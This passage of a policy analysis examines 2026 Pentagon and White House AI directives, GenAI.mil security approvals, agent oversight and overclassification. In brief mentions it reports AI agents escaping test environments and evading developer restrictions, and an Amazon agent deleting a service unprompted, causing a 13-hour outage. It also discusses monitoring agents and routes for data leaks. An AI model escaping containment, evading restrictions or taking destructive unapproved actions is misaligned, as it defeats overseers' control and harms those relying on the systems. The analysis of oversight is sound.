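He also gave every military department and other component 30 days to send the CDAO a catalog of its data at all classification levels, including how to connect to it. Intelligence data was to go through a parallel process on the same schedule. These catalogs serve the same purpose as discovery under Directive 501, but they list collections of data rather than individual reports. An agent could learn from a catalog that the Army keeps helicopter repair records, but not that a particular record explains a crash. A complete catalog would also help a spy decide which databases to attack, so it needs its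 own protection.

A companion memorandum issued the same day ordered the CDAO to turn the core of Advana, the Pentagon's main data analysis system, into a "War Data Platform". Holland & Knight reports that the platform is to provide standardized, secure access to data for "agentic AI and other applications" across the department. The firm warned that contractors' systems would be more exposed to the rest of the department as a result.

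### The Barrier Removal Board and the 30-day target

Hegseth also told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and has authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" that obstruct AI. These include rules on data sharing, testing, contracting and authorities to operate, which are the formal approvals that let software run on a government network.

The board cannot waive a law, so it could not exempt an AI agent at the NSA from the limits on searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. Read literally, "non-statutory" would include executive orders, but Hegseth has no power to let a board set aside a presidential order. The board can probably waive only the Pentagon's own rules. These include many security rules, such as a requirement that a program undergo a particular test before it connects to a database. The Pentagon does not appear to have published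 a list of the board's waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has removed pointless paperwork or useful safeguards.

Another Pentagon memorandum, on defenses against drones, speeds up approvals with more care. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a release summarizing it. Much as in the AI memorandum, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for refusing a request. But they may grant interim approvals only when testing supports a finding that the risk is low or manageable, and they may skip a second weapons safety review only if nothing has changed that creates a new risk. Hegseth's AI memorandum attaches no such conditions to the board's waivers.

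It does set a target for the latest models, which the CDAO must arrange with suppliers to deploy within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon is to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. The target makes sense when models improve quickly, because an office with last year's model may be doing work by hand that the new one could do.

A month is not long enough to learn how often a model fails, however, if the failures are rare. If an agent completes *n* independent test tasks without a single failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below

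3 / *n*.

At 100 tasks a day, 30 days of perfect results would show only that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. An agent that then performs 10,000 tasks a day could still fail almost ten times a day. To rule out a failure rate worse than one in a million, the tester would need three million tasks without a failure, and the count starts again with each new model. Suppliers can help by giving the Pentagon early access, and results from an older model are some guide to a newer one. But under the target, officials will always be estimating *q*, the chance of a leak or harmful act, for a model that is new to them.

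### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements cover networks for secret data and more highly classified systems. Some companies already had contracts, while others were still working out the details. The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available.

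Anthropic was not on the list, although its model Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In his memorandum, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. After the May announcement, Michael said that relying on any one partner would be "irresponsible" and that one partner had not wanted to work on the Pentagon's terms.

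Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws or fails. It also means more models to test, each with its own flaws and updates. If each of the eight suppliers provided one model and updated it four times a year, testers would have 32 new versions to check each year, or about one every 11 days.

### NSPM-11

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI and national security, and organizes the new policy around four "pillars":

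| Pillar | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" |
| Adaptation | Fit commercial and open-source AI to their missions, and share the results across agencies |
| Assurance | Test systems for reliability and security, and make sure that no company can switch off or alter a system without the government's approval |
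| Accountability | Obey the Constitution and privacy law, with commanders and agency heads answerable for it |

The most important provision for access orders the DNI, the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy and the director of NSA to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves" within 120 days, for missions their agencies share. An enclave is a separately protected part of a network. An exchange could help where the CDAO lacks authority, if the agencies agreed to contribute the kind of record that a freighter investigation needs.

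The order does not specify who may refuse to contribute or who settles disputes. Agencies that exchange models could also spread any secrets trained into the models, and those secrets would not be in a separate file that the receiving agency's access controls could protect.

The 120 days ended on October 3, which was also the deadline for a joint strategy on baseline security practices for AI and for standard methods of testing it. White House officials then had to review both before publication. The agencies could therefore have met every deadline and still opened an exchange before anyone had published the security rules for it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) makes the general point that the memorandum treats speed and safety as processes to run in parallel.

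Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this work is finished. Within 90 days, by September 3, the Pentagon was to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and other officials were to produce a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a plan for computing power, and a classified annex. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the updated directive. Outsiders cannot check the annex, and the agencies could start a data exchange without announcing it. Updated procurement processes were also due within 120 days. On October 27, more than three weeks after that deadline, Michael was still asking an advisory board whether the Pentagon's procurement rules suited commercial AI on classified networks, which suggests that at least the procurement work is incomplete.

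#### Critics and replies

The privacy group EPIC objects most to what the new memorandum, NSPM-11, removed. The Biden administration's framework had prohibited some uses of AI, marked others for extra scrutiny, and listed the minimum steps agencies had to take to manage risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 offers nothing comparable. It also objects to a passage about the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too.

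The governance policy due in September could address the first complaint. Under NSPM-11, the policy should include reporting requirements and, where appropriate, match the rules for AI in the rest of the government. But the White House rescinded the old framework in June, so even if the new policy arrives on time, agencies will have had three months to speed up without either one.

Small Wars Journal concedes that the promises on civil liberties are unusually clear, but finds no dedicated body or reporting requirement to enforce them. Vinh Nguyen, formerly NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees more substance in the memorandum. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays he and Horowitz wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), he argues that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together and leaves accountability with the people who already hold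 authority. He wants Congress to write the main protections into law.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. He questions whether the White House will follow its own words, since accountability depends on people who respect checks on their power.

The accountability pillar also leaves a practical problem that none of these critics raises. If the CDAO orders a general to release files over his objection and an agent then leaks them, neither NSPM-11 nor Hegseth's memorandum specifies who answers for the leak. NSPM-11 holds commanders responsible for how their organizations use AI, while the memorandum gave the decision to release the files to the CDAO and Michael. A general who expects to be blamed anyway has a reason to hide data from the catalog.

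### The competition argument

The orders reflect a belief that the United States is in a race it could lose. Hegseth says the country has the best AI companies, the most private capital, and two decades of data from military and intelligence operations that no other military can copy. Commercial models improve month by month, so an advantage comes from using them sooner than an adversary does. If developers cannot reach the data, that advantage is "meaningless". He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

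NSPM-11 adds that America's competitors deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, which implies that they will not slow down if the United States does. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, which supports the memorandum, also predicts that other governments will set up frameworks that speed innovation and secure their advantages.

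Hegseth's conclusion decides whether access passes the test, *p* × *B* > *q* × *L*, before anyone has examined a particular case. It follows only if speed decides the competition, access controls are what slows adoption, and officials can repair errors later. Someone could accept any one of these premises and reject the others.

#### Does speed decide?

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, conclude that AI is now central to American warfighting. They report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury. The American lead over China may also be small. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official quoted in Klare (2026), *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, warned that China may be closer than many American policymakers hope to a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which is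 very good at finding flaws in software. That is a reason to hurry, but equally a reason to worry about opening many databases to one agent, since a rival with such a model would be better at breaking in.

How much speed is worth depends on the task. Let *b* be the daily gain from using a new system, and *d* the number of days that further testing would take. If testing lowers the chance of a serious accident from *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>2</sub>, waiting is worthwhile when

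(*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>) × *L* > *b* × *d*.

In the invented cases below, 60 days of testing would cut the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent.

| Invented case | *L* | Loss avoided by testing | *b* | Cost of waiting | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that schedules repairs, peacetime | 500 | 10 | 1 | 60 | No |
| Agent that reads every informant's file, peacetime | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 60 | Yes |
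| The same agent, wartime | 50,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,200 | No |

The memorandum tells officials to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war", which in effect means using the wartime value of *b* in peacetime. That reverses the answer for the agent with the informants' files. Hegseth could reply that work done in peacetime helps in war. The Afghan Mission Network is evidence for this, because the coalition got that shared network only after years of fighting on separate ones. But a military can prepare data, interfaces and permissions in advance without giving an untested agent standing access to all the data.

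Getting new models quickly also matters less where other steps are slow. Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, says that some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and deliver (MeriTalk, 2026). An agent that predicts a shortage two years early could be very valuable, but it would hardly matter whether the newest model arrived in 30 days or 90.

#### Are access controls what slows adoption?

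The best public evidence comes from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent panel that advises the Pentagon. For *Building a DoD Data Economy* (2024), the board consulted almost 100 data leaders across the department, along with people from industry and universities. It found that access to data was the central obstacle and that the Data Decrees had been hard to carry out. It also criticized an institutional bias toward "systems security and data hoarding".

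One service member told the board that when airmen bring him an idea for an app, the security staff ask what would happen if the Russians got into the database, and the unit goes "back to pen and paper". He had largely stopped encouraging such projects. Hegseth wants to overrule this kind of refusal, and the person who refuses suffers none of the consequences.

But the board's report uses "access" to mean much more than permission. A naval architect told the board that most test data on ship hulls from before the 1990s exist only as paper reports and printed graphs in repositories that nobody can get into. The board also heard that the Postal Service is sometimes still the fastest and most reliable way to transfer large amounts of data.

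| Obstacle | Would an order from the CDAO remove it? |
|---|---|
| An office refuses out of habit or excessive caution | Yes |
| Old systems cannot exchange data automatically | No, someone must rebuild or replace them |
| Records exist only on paper | No, someone must find and scan them |
| A contractor controls the data | No, the Pentagon must first obtain the rights |
| Classification guidance is missing or wrong | Partly, but an owner who doesn't know how secret a file is cannot safely release it |

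Later statements by officials fit this mixed picture. Roberts told the October audience that his agency had to standardize its processes because inconsistent practices made data hard to share. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that Michael's October 27 study covers security approvals, secure buildings, computing equipment, procurement rules and the limits of existing data platforms. Lawrence reported that the Pentagon also began a pilot that month that uses AI to manage classification, saying its old procedures cause "dysfunction".

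Access controls therefore slow some projects but probably do not explain most of the delay. The board did not rank the causes of delay or estimate how much time each one adds. The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many requests owners have refused since January, why they refused, and how many refusals Michael overturned. If owners have refused only a few dozen, the seven-day rule has solved a small problem.

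#### Can officials repair errors later?

Hegseth wants projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement". This approach works well in software, where an engineer can restore the old version the same afternoon. A wrong forecast for helicopter parts wastes money, but next month's can be better. If an agent deletes records, a backup may restore them.

Leaked secrets are different because better alignment in the next model does not help an informant whom the last one exposed. The premise holds best for agents that make reversible changes to data of modest sensitivity. It fails for an agent with broad access to intelligence sources, where a wrong decision does the most harm.

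Even a reversible error can be corrected only if someone notices it. Nguyen reads NSPM-11 as requiring systems that the government can monitor while they run and cut off when they go wrong. That would be a strong protection, but the public text leaves much of it to later guidance. The text defines "AI incident response", including recovery from lost or spilled data, but none of its instructions use the term.

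Another weakness is that the Pentagon was slow to staff the office that oversees the responsible use of AI, even as it told everyone else to move quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the office had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Other offices also test software and monitor networks, so the vacancies do not show that errors are going unnoticed.

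The memorandum's measures will not correct the balance between speed and security. The CDAO must track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and the Pentagon will base future funding mainly on usage and mission impact. The memorandum does not list leaks or near misses among its measures. A program manager who delays an agent to fix a security flaw will look worse on speed and usage, and may get no credit for preventing an accident.

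### After the summer of 2026

Klare reads the administration's June directives as a turn toward caution, partly because advanced models had already evaded restrictions their developers imposed. NSPM-11 does require testing, and a June 2 executive order created a process for companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Both came before that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, so neither can be a response to them.

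The Pentagon afterward tightened its rules for using AI to write software. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved the instruction on August 31, and it took effect on September 8. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers may not put nonpublic Pentagon information into an AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on the department's own systems. These limits are sensible, but they cover only how people write software and do not change the CDAO's power to order the release of data. MeriTalk does not link the rules to the summer's incidents.

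The White House accord of September 29 did not change that power either. According to the Associated Press, the accord is a voluntary agreement with Trump under which leading technology companies police themselves. It may make the models safer, but it does not govern which files the Pentagon lets them read.

Three weeks later, on October 20, the CDAO's principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, described what the Pentagon's leaders expect of its offices: "you are going to share your data, you're going to expose your data". MeriTalk reported that his office's efforts now span 800 data sources and reach about three million users.

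Michael's October study will examine ways to go faster still. One is a common security approval, which would let a commercial service approved by one part of the Pentagon run in others without a fresh review. Suppliers would not have to prove the same thing to each office, but if the first reviewer missed a flaw, every office that relied on the approval would have it too.

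## Security approval for AI on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

An AI tool may not run on a Pentagon network until an authorizing official has accepted the security risk and issued an authority to operate (ATO). Hegseth's orders to open data did not remove that step, although his Barrier Removal Board can waive some of the rules behind it. Officials apply this process to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI tools. The site opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini, and by mid-April 2026 users had built more than 100,000 agents on it.

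The platform is for unclassified work, including work with controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as contract documents or maintenance records, which agencies must protect even though it is not secret. The same questions will probably come up on classified networks. In Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), Emil Michael said that the Pentagon was starting with unclassified networks because most of its users are on them, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret".

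### How a system gets its approval

U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025), a memorandum from the Army's chief information officer, cites the two main documents behind the process. One is the Pentagon's instruction on its Risk Management Framework, and the other is a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies. Suppose the Army wants to run an agent that predicts shortages of helicopter parts. Its staff would have to:

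1. Categorize the system, by rating the harm if someone stole its data, altered them or made them unavailable. For repair records, alteration may be the worst of these, since a false entry could send up a faulty helicopter.
2. Select security controls from a federal catalog, such as encryption, activity logs and limits on who can log in, and put them in place.
3. Assess whether the controls work, and list the weaknesses that remain.
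4. Ask the authorizing official to accept the remaining risk.
5. Monitor the system, and report changes that might alter the risk.

Officials have already put chatbots through this process. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ*, NIPRGPT, an earlier Air Force chatbot, received its ATO by showing that it met the government's standard security controls and an Air Force instruction. Those controls apply to all information systems, so they cover a chatbot's servers and accounts much better than they cover what it writes.

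The authorizing official is a senior government official, never a contractor. Staff can prepare the whole file, but under the NIST guide only the official can make the decision and sign it. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow testing only, or refuse. In terms of the earlier test, the official asks whether *p* × *B* is greater than *q* × *L* after the controls have reduced *q* and *L*. Approval therefore means that the official judged the remaining risk worth taking, and does not certify that the system is secure.

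If something goes wrong, the official can suspend or withdraw the approval, and the system must then come off the network. The organizations that defend Pentagon networks handle the immediate damage. *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) describes a July 28 memorandum that gives them up to 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command. These limits also apply to AI systems, but they suit human intruders better because an agent could copy millions of files in 72 hours.

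The framework makes the official accountable for the decision but sets no fixed penalty for a bad one. A bad decision harms the people who depended on the data, such as the helicopter crews.

### Reusing and renewing approvals

Repeating these steps for every office would waste a lot of work, so the Pentagon encourages two shortcuts. Under *reciprocity*, one office accepts another's assessment of a product. Under *inheritance*, a system relies on controls that its platform already provides. If a program runs in an approved data center, for example, its staff don't have to prove again that the building has guards.

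Reciprocity saves the most work when many offices use the same product, but it gives up the protection of repeated review. Suppose a product has a flaw that any one assessment has a 20 percent chance of missing. If ten offices rely on a single assessment, there is a 20 percent chance that all ten use the product without knowing about the flaw. A second independent assessment would reduce that chance to 4 percent and a third to 0.8 percent, so two or three assessments would provide nearly all the protection of ten. This works only if the reviewers are independent, because if they all use a checklist that omits the flaw, ten assessments are no more likely to find it than one.

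A third idea is continuous authorization, in which an approval lasts only as long as monitoring shows that the risk is still acceptable. Shery Thomas, a Navy information technology officer quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, said that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking of a "three-year approval process". Staff often treated the ATO as the end of the work.

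On September 24, 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, its replacement for the old framework, which adopts all three ideas. Officials had promised for months to "blow up" the old framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The department said the old framework's reliance on "static checklists and manual processes" left systems vulnerable and delayed new ones. The new construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations). Engineers are to plan security from the start, and automated monitoring is to begin when a system goes into use.

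This is a sensible direction for AI agents, which change too often for an inspection every three years. But the policy was only an outline. AFCEA reported that it was two pages long and contained typos, and that a government shutdown had delayed the plan for carrying it out. The U.S. Army (2025) still cited the old instruction in a memorandum that December. In February 2026, the security vendor SealingTech still expected the Pentagon to finish its guidance "in the coming months", according to its blog post *What's next for the DoW's New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct?* (2026).

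Katie Arrington announced the construct while performing the duties of the Pentagon's chief information officer. Kirsten Davies took over the post in December 2025, and President Trump named her acting national cyber director in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that it was unclear whether she would keep her Pentagon job.

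### ChatGPT's seven months

GenAI.mil's second and third products took much longer to arrive than the Pentagon's target for new models would suggest.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 9 | The Pentagon and OpenAI announce that ChatGPT will join GenAI.mil |
| June 16 | An OpenAI official predicts an announcement in early July |
| August 31 | ChatGPT Mil goes live, on the same day as a government version of Grok |

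The Department of War's February announcement, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, gave no launch date, so the only date OpenAI and the Pentagon clearly missed was the one in July. The launch came 203 days after the announcement. Grok took longer, since the Pentagon had signed an agreement to add it around the time the platform opened.

Hegseth's 30-day target counts from a model's public release, not a contract's signing, and ChatGPT Mil missed it by that measure too. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that the product opened with version 5.4 of OpenAI's model, and that a person familiar with the work promised version 5.6 "soon". In mid-June, Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reported that version 5.4 was already available to federal workers through Amazon's cloud.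 At least 76 days therefore passed between version 5.4's release and its arrival on GenAI.mil.

The first launch is a harsh test of the 30-day target because much of the work happens only once, so how soon version 5.6 follows will be more informative. If the testers have to start again for each version, the target is probably unrealistic. If they repeat only part of the work, they may meet it, but they need to know which earlier findings still hold for the new model.

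#### What the testers looked for

The fullest public account of the testing comes from one unnamed former defense official who had taken part in such tests. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the official calls the process "arduous". It includes finding computing power, tracking users and their individual security conditions, compiling the data the model will use, and anticipating what people will ask it. DISA builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

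A defense official told Nextgov that engineers had kept GenAI.mil's version of ChatGPT separate from the commercial one. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) similarly states that this version runs in an authorized government cloud, with safeguards in the model and the platform.

Security approval concerns whether the system protects data from leaks and intruders. The Department of War announced that ChatGPT Mil was accredited for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's cloud standard for its more sensitive unclassified data, but it published no test results. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that this approval covers the environment and the information in it, and does not establish which model is more accurate or better suited to a task, so a model in an approved environment could still invent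 a part number.

Other staff may test for that. In April, Robert Malpass, the deputy CDAO for intelligence, praised a team working on "how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability" of work that involves AI. His wording suggests the team was still developing its methods.

It is also unclear whether security testing caused most of the delay. The former official's list begins with finding computing power, which has little to do with paperwork, and the Pentagon has not published how much of the 203 days went to computing, contracts, engineering and review. Michael's October study of security approvals could supply that breakdown. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a faster approval would have made ChatGPT available four months sooner or only a week sooner.

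### Agents that inherit the platform's approval

On March 10, Google announced that Gemini users on GenAI.mil could build their own agents with a tool called Agent Designer (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool assembles an agent to do it. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents could carry out multi-step tasks, take in "various data sources", and be given to a whole team for "immediate deployment".

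An unnamed official gave the best-known count in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). By mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them in 1.1 million sessions. A session is one person using one agent once. That averages about eleven sessions per agent. A popular agent may have thousands, so many of the others were probably experiments that their builders soon dropped.

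Official statements support the scale but not the exact figure. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, also gave 100,000 in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), though he gave the period as two weeks. On May 1, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* put the total since the platform opened at "hundreds of thousands". If that means at least 200,000, either the number had roughly doubled in about two weeks or the department was counting differently.

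The Pentagon has not published a rule on whether each of these agents needs its own ATO, but the evidence strongly suggests that they don't. The Department of War announced at the platform's launch that every tool on it was certified for CUI at Impact Level 5. ChatGPT Mil later received its own accreditation, so officials do review each new product. But Breaking Defense reports that the agents as a group have an ATO at that level, and the official it quotes describes a framework of "clear operational boundaries" rather than a review of each agent. "Immediate deployment" also leaves no time for individual reviews, since 103,000 of them at an hour each would take one person more than fifty working years.

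Most agents on GenAI.mil should inherit the platform's security approval. Many popular agents draft routine staff papers, which a person is supposed to check before submitting. Authorizing officials don't have to approve every spreadsheet an employee makes in an approved program, and an agent that turns a soldier's own notes into a report needs no more scrutiny than a spreadsheet does.

An agent that can send messages or change records poses different risks from one that can't, even if the same person built both just as quickly. Breaking Defense cites a case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which an Amazon agent purportedly chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting over. The service was down for 13 hours. The agent didn't need a human's permission to do this, so a review of the data center's security would not have prevented it.

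Army Cyber Command handles its agents more cautiously. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* that his staff ask whether to let an agent do each task "on its own" or have a human check it. They give an agent more independence as it proves reliable, and in October a person was still checking all of the work.

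The Pentagon could not review every agent on GenAI.mil this way, but it could review the few that matter most. If 1 percent of the 103,000 agents could change other people's records or send data out of the platform, about 1,000 would need review. Four reviewers could finish them in a year if each review took a day. The Pentagon would first have to identify those agents, and it has not published a breakdown of what its agents can do.

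### What changes after the signature

An authorization to operate (ATO) describes a system as it was when the assessor examined it. That works fairly well for a payroll program, which behaves the same way until someone rewrites it. But an agent's behavior can change when its supplier updates the model, even if nobody at the Pentagon has changed the agent itself.

GenAI.mil now has models from three suppliers. If each supplier updates its model four times a year, there will be 36 updates in three years, the usual life of an old-style approval. Suppose each update has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious new fault. The chance of at least one such fault after an official approves the system is 1 − 0.98<sup>36</sup>, or about 52 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and an update may also remove faults, but small risks from individual updates can add up to a large one over the life of an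 approval.

Agents also gain access after approval. In June the CDAO (2026) announced that it was adding the data behind GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching Pentagon policy, to GenAI.mil. Adding policy documents is sensible, but many sensible additions can together create a security concern. An agent can leak data from any source it can read through any channel it can write to, so the number of possible routes is the number of sources multiplied by the number of channels. An assessor who approves an agent with two sources and one channel has two routes to examine. If users later add four sources and two channels, the agent has 18 routes, 16 of which the assessor has not examined.

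The Pentagon's process does require a new approval when an AI tool's access grows to include more sensitive data. eJARVIS, which helps the Air Force analyze data on energy at its bases, was approved for Impact Level 4 in May 2024. U.S. Space Force's *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA’s eJARVIS* explains that the tool needed a further approval before it could handle more sensitive data at Level 5. But adding ten new sources at the same level does not trigger this kind of approval, even if an agent could combine them to reveal a secret, as the supply clerk's agent did with hotel bookings and canceled leave.

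#### Who signs, and whose data

The official who signs the approval may also bear little of the harm if data leaks. If the Army puts its repair records into an agent on GenAI.mil, the platform's authorizing official accepts the risk of running the system, but the Army suffers if an adversary learns which helicopters cannot fly. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly who signed the approval for GenAI.mil.

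The Navy has dealt with this by adding its own restriction. It made GenAI.mil the required platform for generative AI on CUI and told its commands to move to it by April 30. But according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), Navy guidance forbids users to enter personally identifiable or health information, even though the platform is approved for CUI. The Navy knows its sailors' records and would have to answer to them for a breach. A technical block on such data would be safer, because the rule depends on users obeying it, and somebody in a hurry may paste in a roster with names and birth dates.

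A more general solution would require two signatures to give an agent a new data source, one from the platform's authorizing official and one from the data's owner. This would slow down additions, and owners would sometimes refuse out of habit, but someone who knows what the records could reveal would review each request. Hegseth's seven-day deadline for justifying refusals would limit the delay.

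The Pentagon does not appear to have published guidance in 2026 on when a new model version, tool or data source requires a new approval for an agent. Davies's July memorandum covers the organizations that watch for intrusions, and her August rules on AI-written code cover software developers. The joint strategy on AI security practices that NSPM-11 required by October 3 might include such guidance. Until some guidance exists, each authorizing official has to decide which changes require a new approval.

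### Slow paperwork or a person who can refuse

Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told an intelligence conference in April that five to ten years was too long for the military to take to bring in something new. Malpass, on the same stage, said he was "on team 'Go Fast'". There is some evidence of what the military can lose by waiting. The Pentagon told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. This is the department's account of its own platform, but even half that saving would be valuable.

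It is a weaker argument for rushing ChatGPT, though, because the Airborne Corps did that work before ChatGPT arrived. During those seven months, staff who wanted an AI tool for unclassified work already had Gemini. The daily loss from waiting, *b* in the last section's formula, was therefore the difference between having two good chatbots and having one. A defense official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for search and ChatGPT for writing, which is a real difference but not an urgent one. Delay would have done far more harm in early December 2025, when the platform had no tools on it. The Pentagon should probably review a first tool more quickly than a third.

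Some criticism of security paperwork is fair. Michele Iversen, who spent 34 years in government and worked with the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command, complains in ExecutiveBiz's *Michele Iversen Chertoff Group on Cyber, Supply Chain, AI* that too many security staff care more about compliance than about reducing risk. She also warns that AI models drift and that an attacker needs very little corrupted data to compromise one. For both problems, she recommends "ownership" instead of more checklists. She compares a system's developer to a civil engineer, who cannot leave public safety to someone else.

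The best argument for keeping an authorizing official is that only a person can decide that an agent is still a bad idea when a checklist shows every control in place. Automated monitoring can't replace that judgment either, because someone must still have the authority to turn an agent off.

The official's power to refuse weakens as more people depend on the system. In a conference speech that DefenseScoop reported in April, Glassman said that staff were "pressurized" to use GenAI.mil at a time when the department had lost many good people and was dealing with a war with Iran. By the end of August the platform had attracted 1.7 million users. The official could have refused the ATO in December 2025 and inconvenienced almost nobody, but withdrawing it now would stop work across the department. The Navy has told its commands to use nothing else for this kind of data.

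Officials are more likely to use their power to refuse if they can apply it to part of the platform instead of all of it. They could suspend one model and leave the other two running, which became possible only when ChatGPT and Grok were added. They could also switch off a single ability, such as sending email, for every agent. Such conditions are easiest to write into the authorization to operate (ATO) before the launch, when the supplier still needs approval.

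## Overclassification and the Pentagon's automated classification pilot

An AI agent's permissions work as intended only if the files it reads are marked correctly. If someone has marked a routine parts list secret, an agent on an unclassified network can't use it, however carefully an authorizing official reviewed the agent. Overclassification means classifying information when the rules do not justify it, or at a higher level than they justify. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools meant to reduce overclassification.

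### Original and derivative decisions

An *original* classification decision is the first finding that a particular fact needs protection, and only an official with written authority can make one. President Obama's instructions, printed in the Federal Register (2010), limited that authority to people or positions with a "demonstrable and continuing need" for it. infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) put the number of such officials at 2,362 across the government in fiscal 2011, then the lowest on record.

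A *derivative* decision applies an earlier decision to a new document. Suppose an Air Force general decides that the maximum range of a new radar is secret and records this in a classification guide. An engineer who mentions the range in an email must then mark the email secret. She needs no special authority because she is only applying the general's decision.

Nearly all classification is derivative. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, gives 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones for fiscal 2016, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one. The figures come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government. They measure volume, not error, and many of that year's derivative decisions relied on older originals. But they suggest that one bad entry in a classification guide can affect many later decisions.

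The guides can also be vague, which leaves the engineer to choose the classification. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, complained in 2025 that some allow the same document to be either unclassified or top secret, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*.

### Why officials mark too high

An official who marks a real secret too low may lose her clearance or her job, but probably nothing will happen to her if she marks a harmless fact too high. The 9/11 Commission also noticed this imbalance. The rules do address overclassification. The Obama administration's order allows agencies to punish people who knowingly or negligently classify information improperly, and an older Air Force instruction told supervisors to rate how well staff designated and managed classified information. But the federal regulations published online in the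 eCFR do not require an official to write down the expected damage when making an original classification decision. The official only has to be able to describe it later if asked, so a reviewer may find no written reasoning to check.

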